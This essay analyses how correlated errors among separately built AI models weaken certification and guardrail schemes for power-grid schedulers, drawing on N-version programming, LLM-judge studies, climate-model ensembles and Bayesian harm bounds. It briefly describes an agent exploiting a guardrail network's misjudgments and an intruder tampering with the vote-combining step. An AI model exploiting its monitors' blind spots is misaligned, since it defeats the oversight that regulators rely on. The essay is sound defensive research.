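*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests,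 with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all the programs. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million test cases.

The programs were reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed. The test statistic was 100.5, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California versions failed on all of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two would have been unlikely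 to share even one.

The causes were mostly gaps in understanding. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results when the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused either mistake. By their preliminary count, about half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

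Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly. They said the experiment had tested a casual classroom process on a small problem, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. A stricter experiment at UCLA had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also argued that the UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in so much detail that the programs could hardly differ.

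Their best answer was a replication by a NASA group that included one of the critics. The group ran 20 versions from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. This account comes from one side of the dispute, and the critics were right that a few hundred lines of student code are very different from a flight control system. Lyu, one of the original critics, still called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk in 2005.

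Majority voting still reduced failures. According to the figures in the reply, a single version failed on about 1 input in 1,400, and groups of three with a majority vote failed on about 1 in 25,000. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on roughly 1 in a million, so a regulator that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of almost 40.

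### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that requires no contact between the authors. Some inputs are simply harder to handle correctly than others. Let t(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability t(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

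P(both fail) = E[t²] = p² + Var(t),

where p = E[t] is the failure rate of a single version and Var(t) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The last step is just the definition of variance. A variance can't be negative, so under this model two versions never fail together less often than independence predicts, and they match it only if every input is equally hard.

For the grid, suppose that a newly built world model has a 0.1% chance of misjudging a schedule in 90% of hours and a 10% chance in the other 10%, when the weather is severe. Its overall error rate is 1.09%. If errors were independent, two such models would both be wrong in about 1 hour in 8,400. Instead, they are both wrong in about 1 hour in 1,000, or 8.4 times as often. When one model is wrong, there is a 92% chance that the weather is severe, so the other has about a 9% chance of being wrong too. Adding a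 third model only reduces the rate at which all of them are wrong to about 1 hour in 10,000.

In the worst case, every builder makes the same mistake in some situation, so t(x) is 1 there. If nobody who builds grid models thinks of the link between cold weather and gas supply, adding a tenth provider would not help on the nights when that link matters. The difficulty model that Toups and colleagues fitted to commercial AI systems follows the same logic.

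Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, t_A or t_B, and

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(t_A, t_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose one grid model is less accurate in severe cold and another in severe heat, and that each kind of weather makes up 10% of hours. Each model has a 0.1 chance of error in its own bad weather and 0.001 the rest of the time. Their individual error rates are still 0.0109, but they are both wrong in only about 1 hour in 48,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong nearly six times as often, and two models with the same weakness would both be wrong 48 times as often.

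It is less certain that anyone can achieve this in practice. Littlewood reached a similar result for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* and described it as a theoretical possibility. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a negative covariance as unlikely, although forced diversity does no worse than Eckhardt and Lee's result even when the covariance is positive. A model derived from physics and a model learned from operating records would probably differ on many ordinary days. But both might predict poorly in exceptional cold spells, because the records contain few of them and the equations may leave out frozen gas wells.

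A regulator therefore needs more than separate teams. It would want providers whose models make errors in different conditions, and it would need to know what those conditions are.

### When AI models are wrong together

Cost used to confine N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The errors that language models share will matter if the same few models write all the versions or underlie several providers' world models. Researchers have measured these shared errors on a large scale, though mainly with exam questions.

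*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Using only those questions keeps accurate models from seeming similar just because they are both right. On Helm, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

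The researchers then estimated how agreement varies with the characteristics of the two models. The table shows the change in agreement in percentage points, and the last row is a sum of coefficients they published.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

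On Helm, shared errors were much more strongly associated with accuracy than with having the same developer. A regulator that chose the three most accurate world models from three different companies might therefore get three that are unusually alike. Company names can also be a poor guide to how different two models are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

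This measure is limited for certification because it shows how alike the errors are when both models are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Two models that rarely fail on the same question could still score highly. Some agreement is also expected because exam writers invent plausible wrong options, and people who don't know the answer would tend to choose the same ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that takes in both right and wrong answers and corrects for accuracy:

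κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the chance that two models give the same answer to a question, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of questions with four options would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is 0.57. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone would produce, and 1 means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have grown more capable.

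The researchers then had nine models judge whether free-form answers from 39 models were correct, without showing the judges the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is deserved, because more accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%.

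Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models by marking their correct answers as wrong. If a regulator used one provider's model to review another's, the review would therefore appear to confirm any omission the two shared, and a better model might fail on the points where it was more accurate than the reviewer.

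A recent legal benchmark shows how much shared errors can reduce the accuracy of a group of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and the worst got 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers attribute the vote's poor result to these correlated errors.

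The wide range of ability among the 15 models cannot explain the result on its own, because if they had made independent errors at their actual rates, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The range does mean that weak models with similar misconceptions could outvote a few strong ones. The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, which would help anyone who could not tell in advance which model was best.

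The models also grouped by ability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This fits the pattern on Helm, but this comparison includes correct answers as well as errors, and strong models agree on the many questions they get right.

### A blind spot that was a marking error

In overlapping provision, the failures that matter most are those common to every model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) shows how these failures limit any group of models whose joint output is always one member's answer. If the models are all wrong together on a fraction β of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than a fraction 1 − β. The correlation between pairs of models does not determine β, a problem that also arose with the hundred certificates.

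The share of unsafe designs that each pair of models misses in common doesn't determine the share that all the models miss. Suppose three providers' models each miss half of all unsafe designs, and each pair misses a quarter in common, as independence predicts. The unsafe designs might fall into four equal groups, with all three models catching the first group and a different pair missing each of the others. Then no unsafe design gets past all three. But with the same individual and pairwise rates, all three models might instead miss the first group and a different single model miss each of the others, so that a quarter of unsafe designs get past all three.

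The same paper measured β for 67 models from 21 providers. In June 2026 it reported that all 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. This looked like strong evidence that the whole industry shared a blind spot.

A correction published in September, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), traces 16 of the 17 cases to faulty grading and one to an answer that had been cut short. Some reference answers were in a form such as "x=5" that no model's response could match. The corrected count is 0 of 330. A similar result on hard science questions also disappeared, because most of the questions that every model had got wrong made no sense without their multiple-choice options. At least one model correctly answered each of the 54 that did make sense under the main marking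 rule, although four had no correct answer from any model under the strictest rule.

Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, also studied how evaluation errors contribute to the set of questions that no model in a group seems able to solve, using more than 206,000 pairs of questions and models from six benchmarks. The Colombian benchmark has examples too. Of the five questions that all 15 models missed, one referred to a document they had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. Faulty answer keys could also account for some of the similarity among accurate models in the leaderboard studies, because when a key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked as making the same error.

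The corrected figures are encouraging about groups of models, but they fall far short of what certification needs. With no failures in 330 questions, the true failure rate could still be almost 1%. It is also fairly easy for at least one of 67 models to be right, and according to the correction, the difficulty is now knowing which model to trust on each question. In certification, the one correct model might be the only one to reject a scheduler.

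Errors in marking can also hide shared faults. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their test would have missed a fault common to all 27 versions and the reference program. If a regulator judged the providers' models against a reference simulator that left out the link between cold and gas, the models could all share that omission and still get full marks.

### Climate models and their ancestors

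Climate models are much closer to world models than systems that answer exam questions are, because they predict how a physical system behaves. Dozens of institutes run their own, but many of these models are related. Norway's main climate model was developed from an American one, Australia's ACCESS uses the atmosphere component of the UK Met Office's model, and several European groups use the same ocean model, NEMO. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the ancestry of 167 climate models in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (2023) and sorted them into 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties.

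In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Pennell and Reichler looked at the models' errors instead of their code. They compared how 24 models simulated the climate of the twentieth century and asked how many independent models would contain the same amount of information. Their estimates were between 7.5 and 9. A simple formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of N models have the same size and an average correlation r, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

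N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

independent models. With 24 models and an r of only 0.1, N_eff is 7.3. Even an unlimited number of models would count as no more than 10.

Common ancestry only partly explains why climate models share errors. Across three successive generations, models from several families have tended to produce a false band of heavy rain south of the equator in the Pacific. Tropical clouds and their interaction with the ocean are hard for every group to represent, as Eckhardt and Lee's explanation would suggest. Modelling groups also use the same inputs for joint experiments, such as histories of greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, so an error in those inputs would affect all their models.

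The mean of many climate models still tends to match observations better than most single models do, but the number of institutes is a poor guide to how much better. For certification, a regulator could ask each provider to disclose where its code, starting models and data came from. Climate scientists could trace these families largely because the groups document their models, whereas commercial providers would have more reason to keep such information secret. Knowing how models are related also wouldn't reveal errors that unrelated builders make because the problem is hard.

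Researchers can compare climate models with more than a century of observations from the same planet, an advantage certifiers would lack because a new AI scheduler has no history. But power grids produce data every few seconds, so for ordinary conditions, grid modellers would have more to learn from than climate modellers do.

### What providers would have to vary

None of these studies tested a Scientist AI, or any world model used to certify other systems. Their error rates also don't translate directly, because a Predictor gives a probability instead of choosing one answer. Two Predictors could both underestimate the risk of a blackout, but by different amounts, so that only one of them approves the scheduler. The studies are more useful as a guide to where shared errors could come from. The grid examples in the table are illustrations.

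| What providers might share | How every model could get the same error | What a provider could change |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | The list of relevant variables leaves out gas supply | Do its own analysis of hazards |
| Data | The records cover only mild winters | Use other regions and periods, or run physical tests |
| Prior | The starting assumptions make a hidden common cause look improbable | Describe theories in a different formal language |
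| Architecture | The model sees only the past few days and misses a slow fall in stored gas | Use another type of network, or engineers' equations |
| Training method | The step that separates claims from facts accepts false design limits | Use a different procedure |
| Tests | Everyone corrects the faults that one benchmark reveals | Keep separate, private tests |

The evidence for these sources is uneven. For data, Bommasani and colleagues found in a controlled experiment that training on the same sample usually increased shared failures. For architecture, the evidence is the associations on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which do not prove that architecture was the cause. For tests, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Nobody seems to have measured how much the choice of prior matters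 for world models of this kind.

The Scientist AI is trained to match the posterior, so the choice of prior affects whether separately built models make different errors. If three providers started with the same prior and the same data and trained perfectly, they would all get the same posterior, including its mistakes, whatever networks they used.

Better training can therefore make models more alike. Suppose that the common posterior would clear 1 unsafe scheduler in 2,000, and that imperfect training makes each of three providers' models wrongly clear another 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. About a third of each model's wrong clearances then come from the posterior, and all three models share them. If training errors fall by a factor of ten, each model becomes much more accurate, but the shared portion of its errors rises to more than 80%. The rate at which all three fail together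 stays at about 1 in 2,000. The link Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and shared errors might have a similar cause, though their data cannot establish this.

Different priors would break this pattern mainly where evidence is scarce. For example, the theory that severe cold affects both demand and gas supply might take ten more bits to describe in one provider's formal language than the theory without the link, so its prior is lower by a factor of 1,024. In another provider's language, where common causes are easy to express, it might take only three more bits, a factor of 8. If the records are 100 times more likely with the link than without it, the first provider gives the link a probability of about 9% and the second about 93%. If they were a million times more likely, both providers would be almost certain of the link. Different priors are therefore most valuable for rare events,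 where it is also hardest to judge which prior is right.

A provider that ignores good data to make its model different will make more errors of its own, and those errors are useful only if they occur where the other models are reliable. Some things may also be impossible to vary. For example, there is only one record of what happened to gas wells in Texas in February 2021. And if every provider adopted LawZero's design, a weakness in it would affect them all.

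Researchers could test directly whether separately built models make different errors. They could build several world models of one grid, changing one ingredient at a time, and count how many unsafe schedulers all of them clear. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unsafe schedulers would get past every model, they would need about 3,000 unsafe schedulers, representative of those that developers would submit, and at least one model would have to refuse each. They would also have to test the models on conditions absent from the training data. The February 2021 storm would be an obvious choice, but any world model built from a language model has probably been trained on accounts of it.

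## Combining several theories or several models

A single Scientist AI already weighs many theories that explain the same data, so a regulator might ask whether it needs a second provider. That depends on how the theories' predictions are turned into a decision and which errors all the theories share.

### The average and the most cautious theory

Suppose the Scientist AI has two theories about a grid. In the first, severe cold raises demand but does not affect gas supply, and the chance of a large blackout is 1 in 2,500 per winter. In the second, cold affects both, and the chance is 1 in 50. The records contain few severe winters, so the first theory has a posterior probability of 97% and the second 3%. The average prediction is

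0.97 × 1/2,500 + 0.03 × 1/50 ≈ 1 in 1,010.

This is just within the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the scheduler gets its certificate. Under a rule that uses the most cautious plausible theory, the figure would be 1 in 50 and the scheduler would not get a certificate.

For one grid, the average is the correct estimate if the posterior can be trusted. But if the second theory is true, it is probably true of all thirty grids, and every certificate understates the risk about twentyfold. The average would be the same if the thirty risks were independent. The cautious rule protects against the shared error, but it also refuses a scheduler that has a 97% chance of being safe.

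The definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows both rules. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that a modeller can express as probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can defend any particular probabilities. For human behaviour, which is very hard to model, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check that the specification holds for each one. This applies the cautious rule without a posterior, so nobody has to argue about whether the second theory deserves 3% or 10%, but someone still has to decide which behaviours belong on the list.

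### A bound on the true risk

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns the cautious rule into a mathematical bound. It considers several theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A vote among the theories could overrule the correct one, but the highest estimate of harm among them can never be lower than the correct theory's estimate. In practice, theories are not equally plausible, and some conceivable theory will always predict disaster, so the rule needs a cut-off for plausibility.

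To apply the cut-off, rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its own probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. (The guardrail threshold described earlier is also called α, but it is a different quantity.) The bound is

P(H | τ*, x) ≤ max P(H | τ_i, x), over all theories τ_i in the plausible set.

Here H is harm, x is the situation and the proposed action, τ* is the true theory, and all the probabilities take account of the data so far. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

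α < δ × P_0(τ*),

where P_0(τ*) is the true theory's prior.

The proof relies on the true theory generating the data, so the data are seldom strong evidence against it. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If that never happens, its posterior always exceeds α, so the theory stays in the plausible set, and the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

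Suppose the theory that links cold and gas is true and started with a prior of 10%, and the regulator accepts a δ of 1%. Then α must be below 0.001. The theory's posterior of 3% is well above that, so it stays in the set. The bound is therefore 1 in 50, and the scheduler fails. The guarantee is strong because the 1% covers every query for as long as the system runs. But everyone who relies on the system shares the same 1% risk. If thirty grids use the same Scientist AI and the unlucky case occurs, the bound can fail for all of them.

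The theorem assumes a finite or infinite list of theories that includes the true one, with a prior above zero, and an exact posterior. It doesn't require the observations to be independent, which suits weather and grid records. In a simpler result for independent observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm eventually gives an upper bound. The theorem does not give the amount of data that "eventually" requires.

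Choosing α is the main practical difficulty, since nobody knows the prior of the true theory. If a full theory of the grid takes 1,000 bits to describe and each bit halves the prior, the prior is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and α must be smaller still. The plausible set would keep strange theories until an enormous amount of data counted against them, and a single theory that predicted a blackout from any new scheduler would block every certificate. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong in one situation.

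They tested the trade-off in a small simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions whose rewards it had to learn, for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both. The simulation therefore gives no general reason to prefer the cautious rule. It also shows that capping the risk of each action can still leave a high total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the cap was 10%, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

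### Errors that extra theories leave in place

The bound fails if nobody has proposed the true theory. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations, the posterior then concentrates on the theories that come closest to the truth overall. A theory could come very close if it predicts all the mild hours well and only the few severely cold ones badly. Every theory in the plausible set might then leave out the link between cold and gas, and even the one that predicts the highest risk would underestimate it.

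Missing data does less damage if the right theory is on the list. With no records of severe cold, the posterior for the link stays near its prior, and the cautious rule still takes the link into account if α is small enough. Averaging doesn't protect against missing data in this way, because the link gets only the weight that the prior happened to assign. Both rules can fail if the prior is poor. If the link's prior probability is 1 in 1,000 and the regulator has set α at 0.01, the cautious rule excludes the link until the evidence has raised its probability about tenfold.

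Faulty records are harder to deal with. One theory might predict when blackouts happen and another when the utility records them. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish them. If the utility stops recording some blackouts, the second theory starts to fit the data better, although it is the wrong one to use for safety. A small α keeps both theories in the plausible set at least until the first faulty record, so a system that counts tampering with the records as a harm could try to prevent the tampering.

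The theories also share the neural network that estimates how plausible each one is and how much harm it predicts. If the network underestimates the effect of cold at temperatures below any in its training data, every theory's harm estimate will be too low, and taking the highest will not help much. The 2026 safety paper by Bengio and colleagues proposes conservative margins for such errors, but a margin only works if someone knows roughly how large the error can be. An agent that learns which actions the network misjudges could also exploit those errors.

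The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues includes a guardrail made from another instance of the same Scientist AI, to withhold predictions that would influence the world in unethical ways. A second instance might do that job well, but it would not help find a missing link in the grid model, because it would have the same data, prior and network as the first. A second provider could use different ones. LawZero's guarantee is relative to the posterior and does not cover mistakes in the data, prior or network.

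### Averaging several providers' estimates

If three providers each estimate the risk of a blackout, the simplest way to combine their estimates is to take the mean. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, two providers estimate 1 in 10,000, and the third, whose model includes the link, estimates 1 in 50. The mean is about 1 in 150, so the scheduler fails. If the third provider had estimated 1 in 500, which is still twice the limit, the mean would have been about 1 in 1,360 and the scheduler would have passed. With three providers, any single estimate above 3 in 1,000 puts the mean over the limit, so one provider can block a system with a serious enough warning, but the others can outvote a milder one.

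Two other averages would instead clear the scheduler in the first example. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three estimates, gives about 1 in 1,700, and the median gives 1 in 10,000. Forecasters sometimes prefer such averages because one extreme estimate affects them less, but in certification the extreme estimate may be the only correct one.

Averaging also reduces the random error in the estimates, though by less than it would if the providers' errors were independent. The formula used for the effective number of climate models, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), also applies here. Five models whose errors have an average correlation r of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent models. Averaging them reduces the typical error by 18%, compared with 55% for five independent models. Adding a sixth model with the same correlation raises the effective number only from 1.47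 to 1.5, and adding more can never raise it above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Halving the correlation among the original five would raise it to 2.3.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges, made from five openly available models with two styles of prompt each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as 1.41. Judges from different companies were about as correlated with each other as three judges from Google were.

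The effective number measures how much independent information a group provides, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. When they added three Google models and five weaker ones to the three leading models, the effective number rose to 3.83 but the majority's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a second dataset, the larger group was more accurate, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the three leading models. A regulator could therefore raise the effective number by admitting a poor world model that makes unusual mistakes, but might get worse decisions.

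### A veto and its common causes

The strictest rule lets any provider block a certificate. In the earlier example, where three models each independently miss 5% of unsafe schedulers, this rule certifies only 0.0125% of them.

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor method to allow for shared causes. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the method as dividing each component's failure rate into independent failures and common-cause events that disable the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the share that comes from common causes. If β is 30%, all three models miss the same 1.5% of unsafe schedulers. Each model also misses another 3.5% independently, but all three almost never miss the same scheduler this way, so these misses add less than 0.005%. About 1.5% of unsafe schedulers therefore get through the veto. That is 120 times as many as if all misses were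 independent, but still about a third as many as would get through with a single model.

The drawback, as before, is that the veto rejects about 14% of safe schedulers if each model independently rejects 5%. If 30% of these rejections also had a common cause, the figure would be about 12%. A fourth provider would raise the 14% to 19% and leave the 1.5% almost unchanged.

A β of 30% is only an assumption. *Per-State Signatures* gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher values where components share their design, environment or maintenance. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of nuclear control systems, estimated 12.3% for the hardware of one set of components and 56.8% for its software. About 0.26% of unsafe schedulers would get past all three models with a β of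 5%, and about 2.8% with a β of 56.8%. The veto could therefore let through anywhere from about a nineteenth to more than half as many unsafe schedulers as a single model would.

The record for separately written software is more encouraging. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that in experiments with conventional programs, diverse systems failed 10 to 100 times less often on average, which would correspond to a β of roughly 1% to 10%. But in the commercial AI systems that Toups and colleagues examined, the rate at which all three failed together was often about half the error rate of the best one. World models could fall anywhere in this range. Backups that share a design are at the worse end. According to the same 2020 paper, they were a key factor in the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way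 as the primary ones.

One way to lower β is to include a checker of a completely different kind. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of the Space Shuttle, whose four main computers ran the same software while a fifth ran independently written software. It suggests that a simple system of rules could similarly back up a group of neural networks. For a grid, the rule might be that no schedule may depend on gas for more than a certain share of its reserves when forecasters expect severe cold. Such a rule would be a poor way to run a grid on most days, but it could catch a hazard that three learned models all missed.

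### Majorities and further tests

A majority rule clears a scheduler if at least two of the three models do. Another rule decides at once only when all three agree, and sends every split decision for further testing. The further test is an independent trial that wrongly passes 2% of unsafe schedulers and wrongly fails 2% of safe ones. The table compares these rules under the same assumptions as before.

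| Rule | Unsafe cleared, independent misses | Unsafe cleared, β of 30% | Safe refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Any of three can veto | 0.0125% | 1.5% | 14.3% |
| Test the split decisions | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

If the models' misses are independent, the veto clears far fewer unsafe schedulers than the majority does. Once the models share 30% of their misses, most of that advantage disappears, because neither rule can stop an error that all three models make. If 200 of every 10,000 designs are unsafe, the veto then clears about 3.0 of them and the majority about 3.7. To stop those 0.7 additional unsafe designs, the veto refuses roughly 1,300 more safe ones, so it is worth using only if a false clearance is at least 1,800 times as bad as a false refusal. That is conceivable if a false clearance could cause a blackout on the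 scale of Texas in 2021, but not if the AI only controls the heating in one building.

This comparison depends on the beta-factor method's simplifying assumption that a common cause disables every component in the group. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also lists more detailed methods in its handbook, including one with a separate probability for each number of components that fail together. Suppose each model still misses 5% of unsafe schedulers and shares 30% of its misses, but each shared miss affects only two of the three models. The veto then lets through about 0.1% of unsafe schedulers, since the third model usually rejects the scheduler. The majority vote lets through about 2.6%, since the two mistaken models outvote the third.

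Hossain and colleagues found a similar contrast when they used judges' votes to select reliable training examples. No fixed rule they tried for combining the votes was best both when most judges shared errors and when errors were concentrated in a small group. Measured correlation could even fall while the majority became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to choose the rule. But they had introduced many of these error patterns on purpose, and their method chose a plain majority on all eight outside datasets. For world models, the trusted set would have to include kinds of unsafe schedulers that the models had not seen, and these are hard to obtain.

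Testing the split decisions gives a good balance in the table, but it would require trials for about 1,400 of the 10,000 designs, nearly all of them safe schedulers. The trials also have to be independent of the models. Running the new scheduler alongside the existing one on live measurements would meet this requirement if the trial lasted through a winter.

The rule for combining models that works best before deployment may work badly during operation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that two redundant components can detect an error and switch to a safe state, while three can exclude the faulty one and keep running. Before deployment, a regulator can let any one model veto a new scheduler, because the grid keeps the old one while further tests are run. A guardrail that checks the schedule every hour leaves no time for such tests. If each of three models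 wrongly blocks 1 safe schedule in 1,000, giving each a veto would send the grid to its backup about 26 times a year, compared with 9 for a single model, and each switch carries its own risk. A regulator could reasonably require all three models to clear a scheduler for certification, but only two to clear each hour's schedule.

### How much agreement is worth

When three models from three companies all clear a scheduler, the result is less certain than it would be if their errors were independent. Suppose again that 2% of designs are unsafe. After one clearance, the chance that a scheduler is unsafe is about 1 in 930. Three clearances would reduce it to about 1 in 340,000 if the models were independent, but with a β of 30% they reduce it only to about 1 in 2,800. The second and third clearances together therefore reduce the risk by a factor of three, and a regulator that assumed independence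 would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of 120.

In this example, a unanimous clearance is only slightly more reassuring than a split one. If two models clear the scheduler and one does not, the chance that it is unsafe is about 1 in 1,800. Most lone refusals are false alarms, and when two models clear an unsafe scheduler, the third usually clears it too.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that agreement among AI models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be. Nine models from seven companies each decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of these. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. More elaborate ways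 of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

The figures may exaggerate the problem. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On some of these, model answers counted as wrong may have been defensible. A regulator would also find it hard to rely on the best single judge, since regulators seldom know beforehand which model that is.

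Disagreement between models can also reveal an error and help locate it. If two models estimate the same risk at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, the regulator can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true risk. It can then look for the conditions in which the estimates differ. If they match above −10 °C but diverge below it, engineers know to compare the models' assumptions about those colder conditions and to test the system in them.

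But a regulator that investigates only disagreements will never examine the errors all the models share. In the table, when β is 30% and split decisions go to a trial, nearly nine-tenths of the unsafe schedulers that get through do so because all three models cleared them. Testing a random sample of unanimous clearances would help little, because only about 1 in 2,800 is unsafe. The regulator would do better to pick a few of the cleared schedulers and have people who didn't help build the models search for conditions in which those schedulers would fail.

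### The combining step

Combining the results requires software that gives all three models a description of each scheduler, collects their outputs and applies the rule. Every certificate then depends on that software, however many models are used. If its list of test conditions omits severe cold, three excellent models will agree without any of them having tested the scheduler in severe cold.

Small choices in this step can undo the rule. A Scientist AI can return "no prediction". If the software counts only refusals as objections, a model that abstains because of uncertainty loses its veto in the cases where its uncertainty is greatest. A regulator might also give more weight to models with better records, but in a run of mild winters, a model without the link between cold and gas could easily have the best record. If its weight rises to 90% and two others have 5% each, the three count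 as only about 1.2 models, even if their errors are independent.

The combining step is also an attractive target, because an intruder who alters it doesn't have to break into three providers. Under some combining rules, controlling one provider is enough to change the result. Suppose two models estimate the risk at 1 in 100, and an intruder changes the third estimate to 1 in a trillion. The geometric mean falls to about 1 in 215,000, far below the limit. The ordinary mean would still be 1 in 150, but one absurdly high estimate can raise it enough to block any scheduler.

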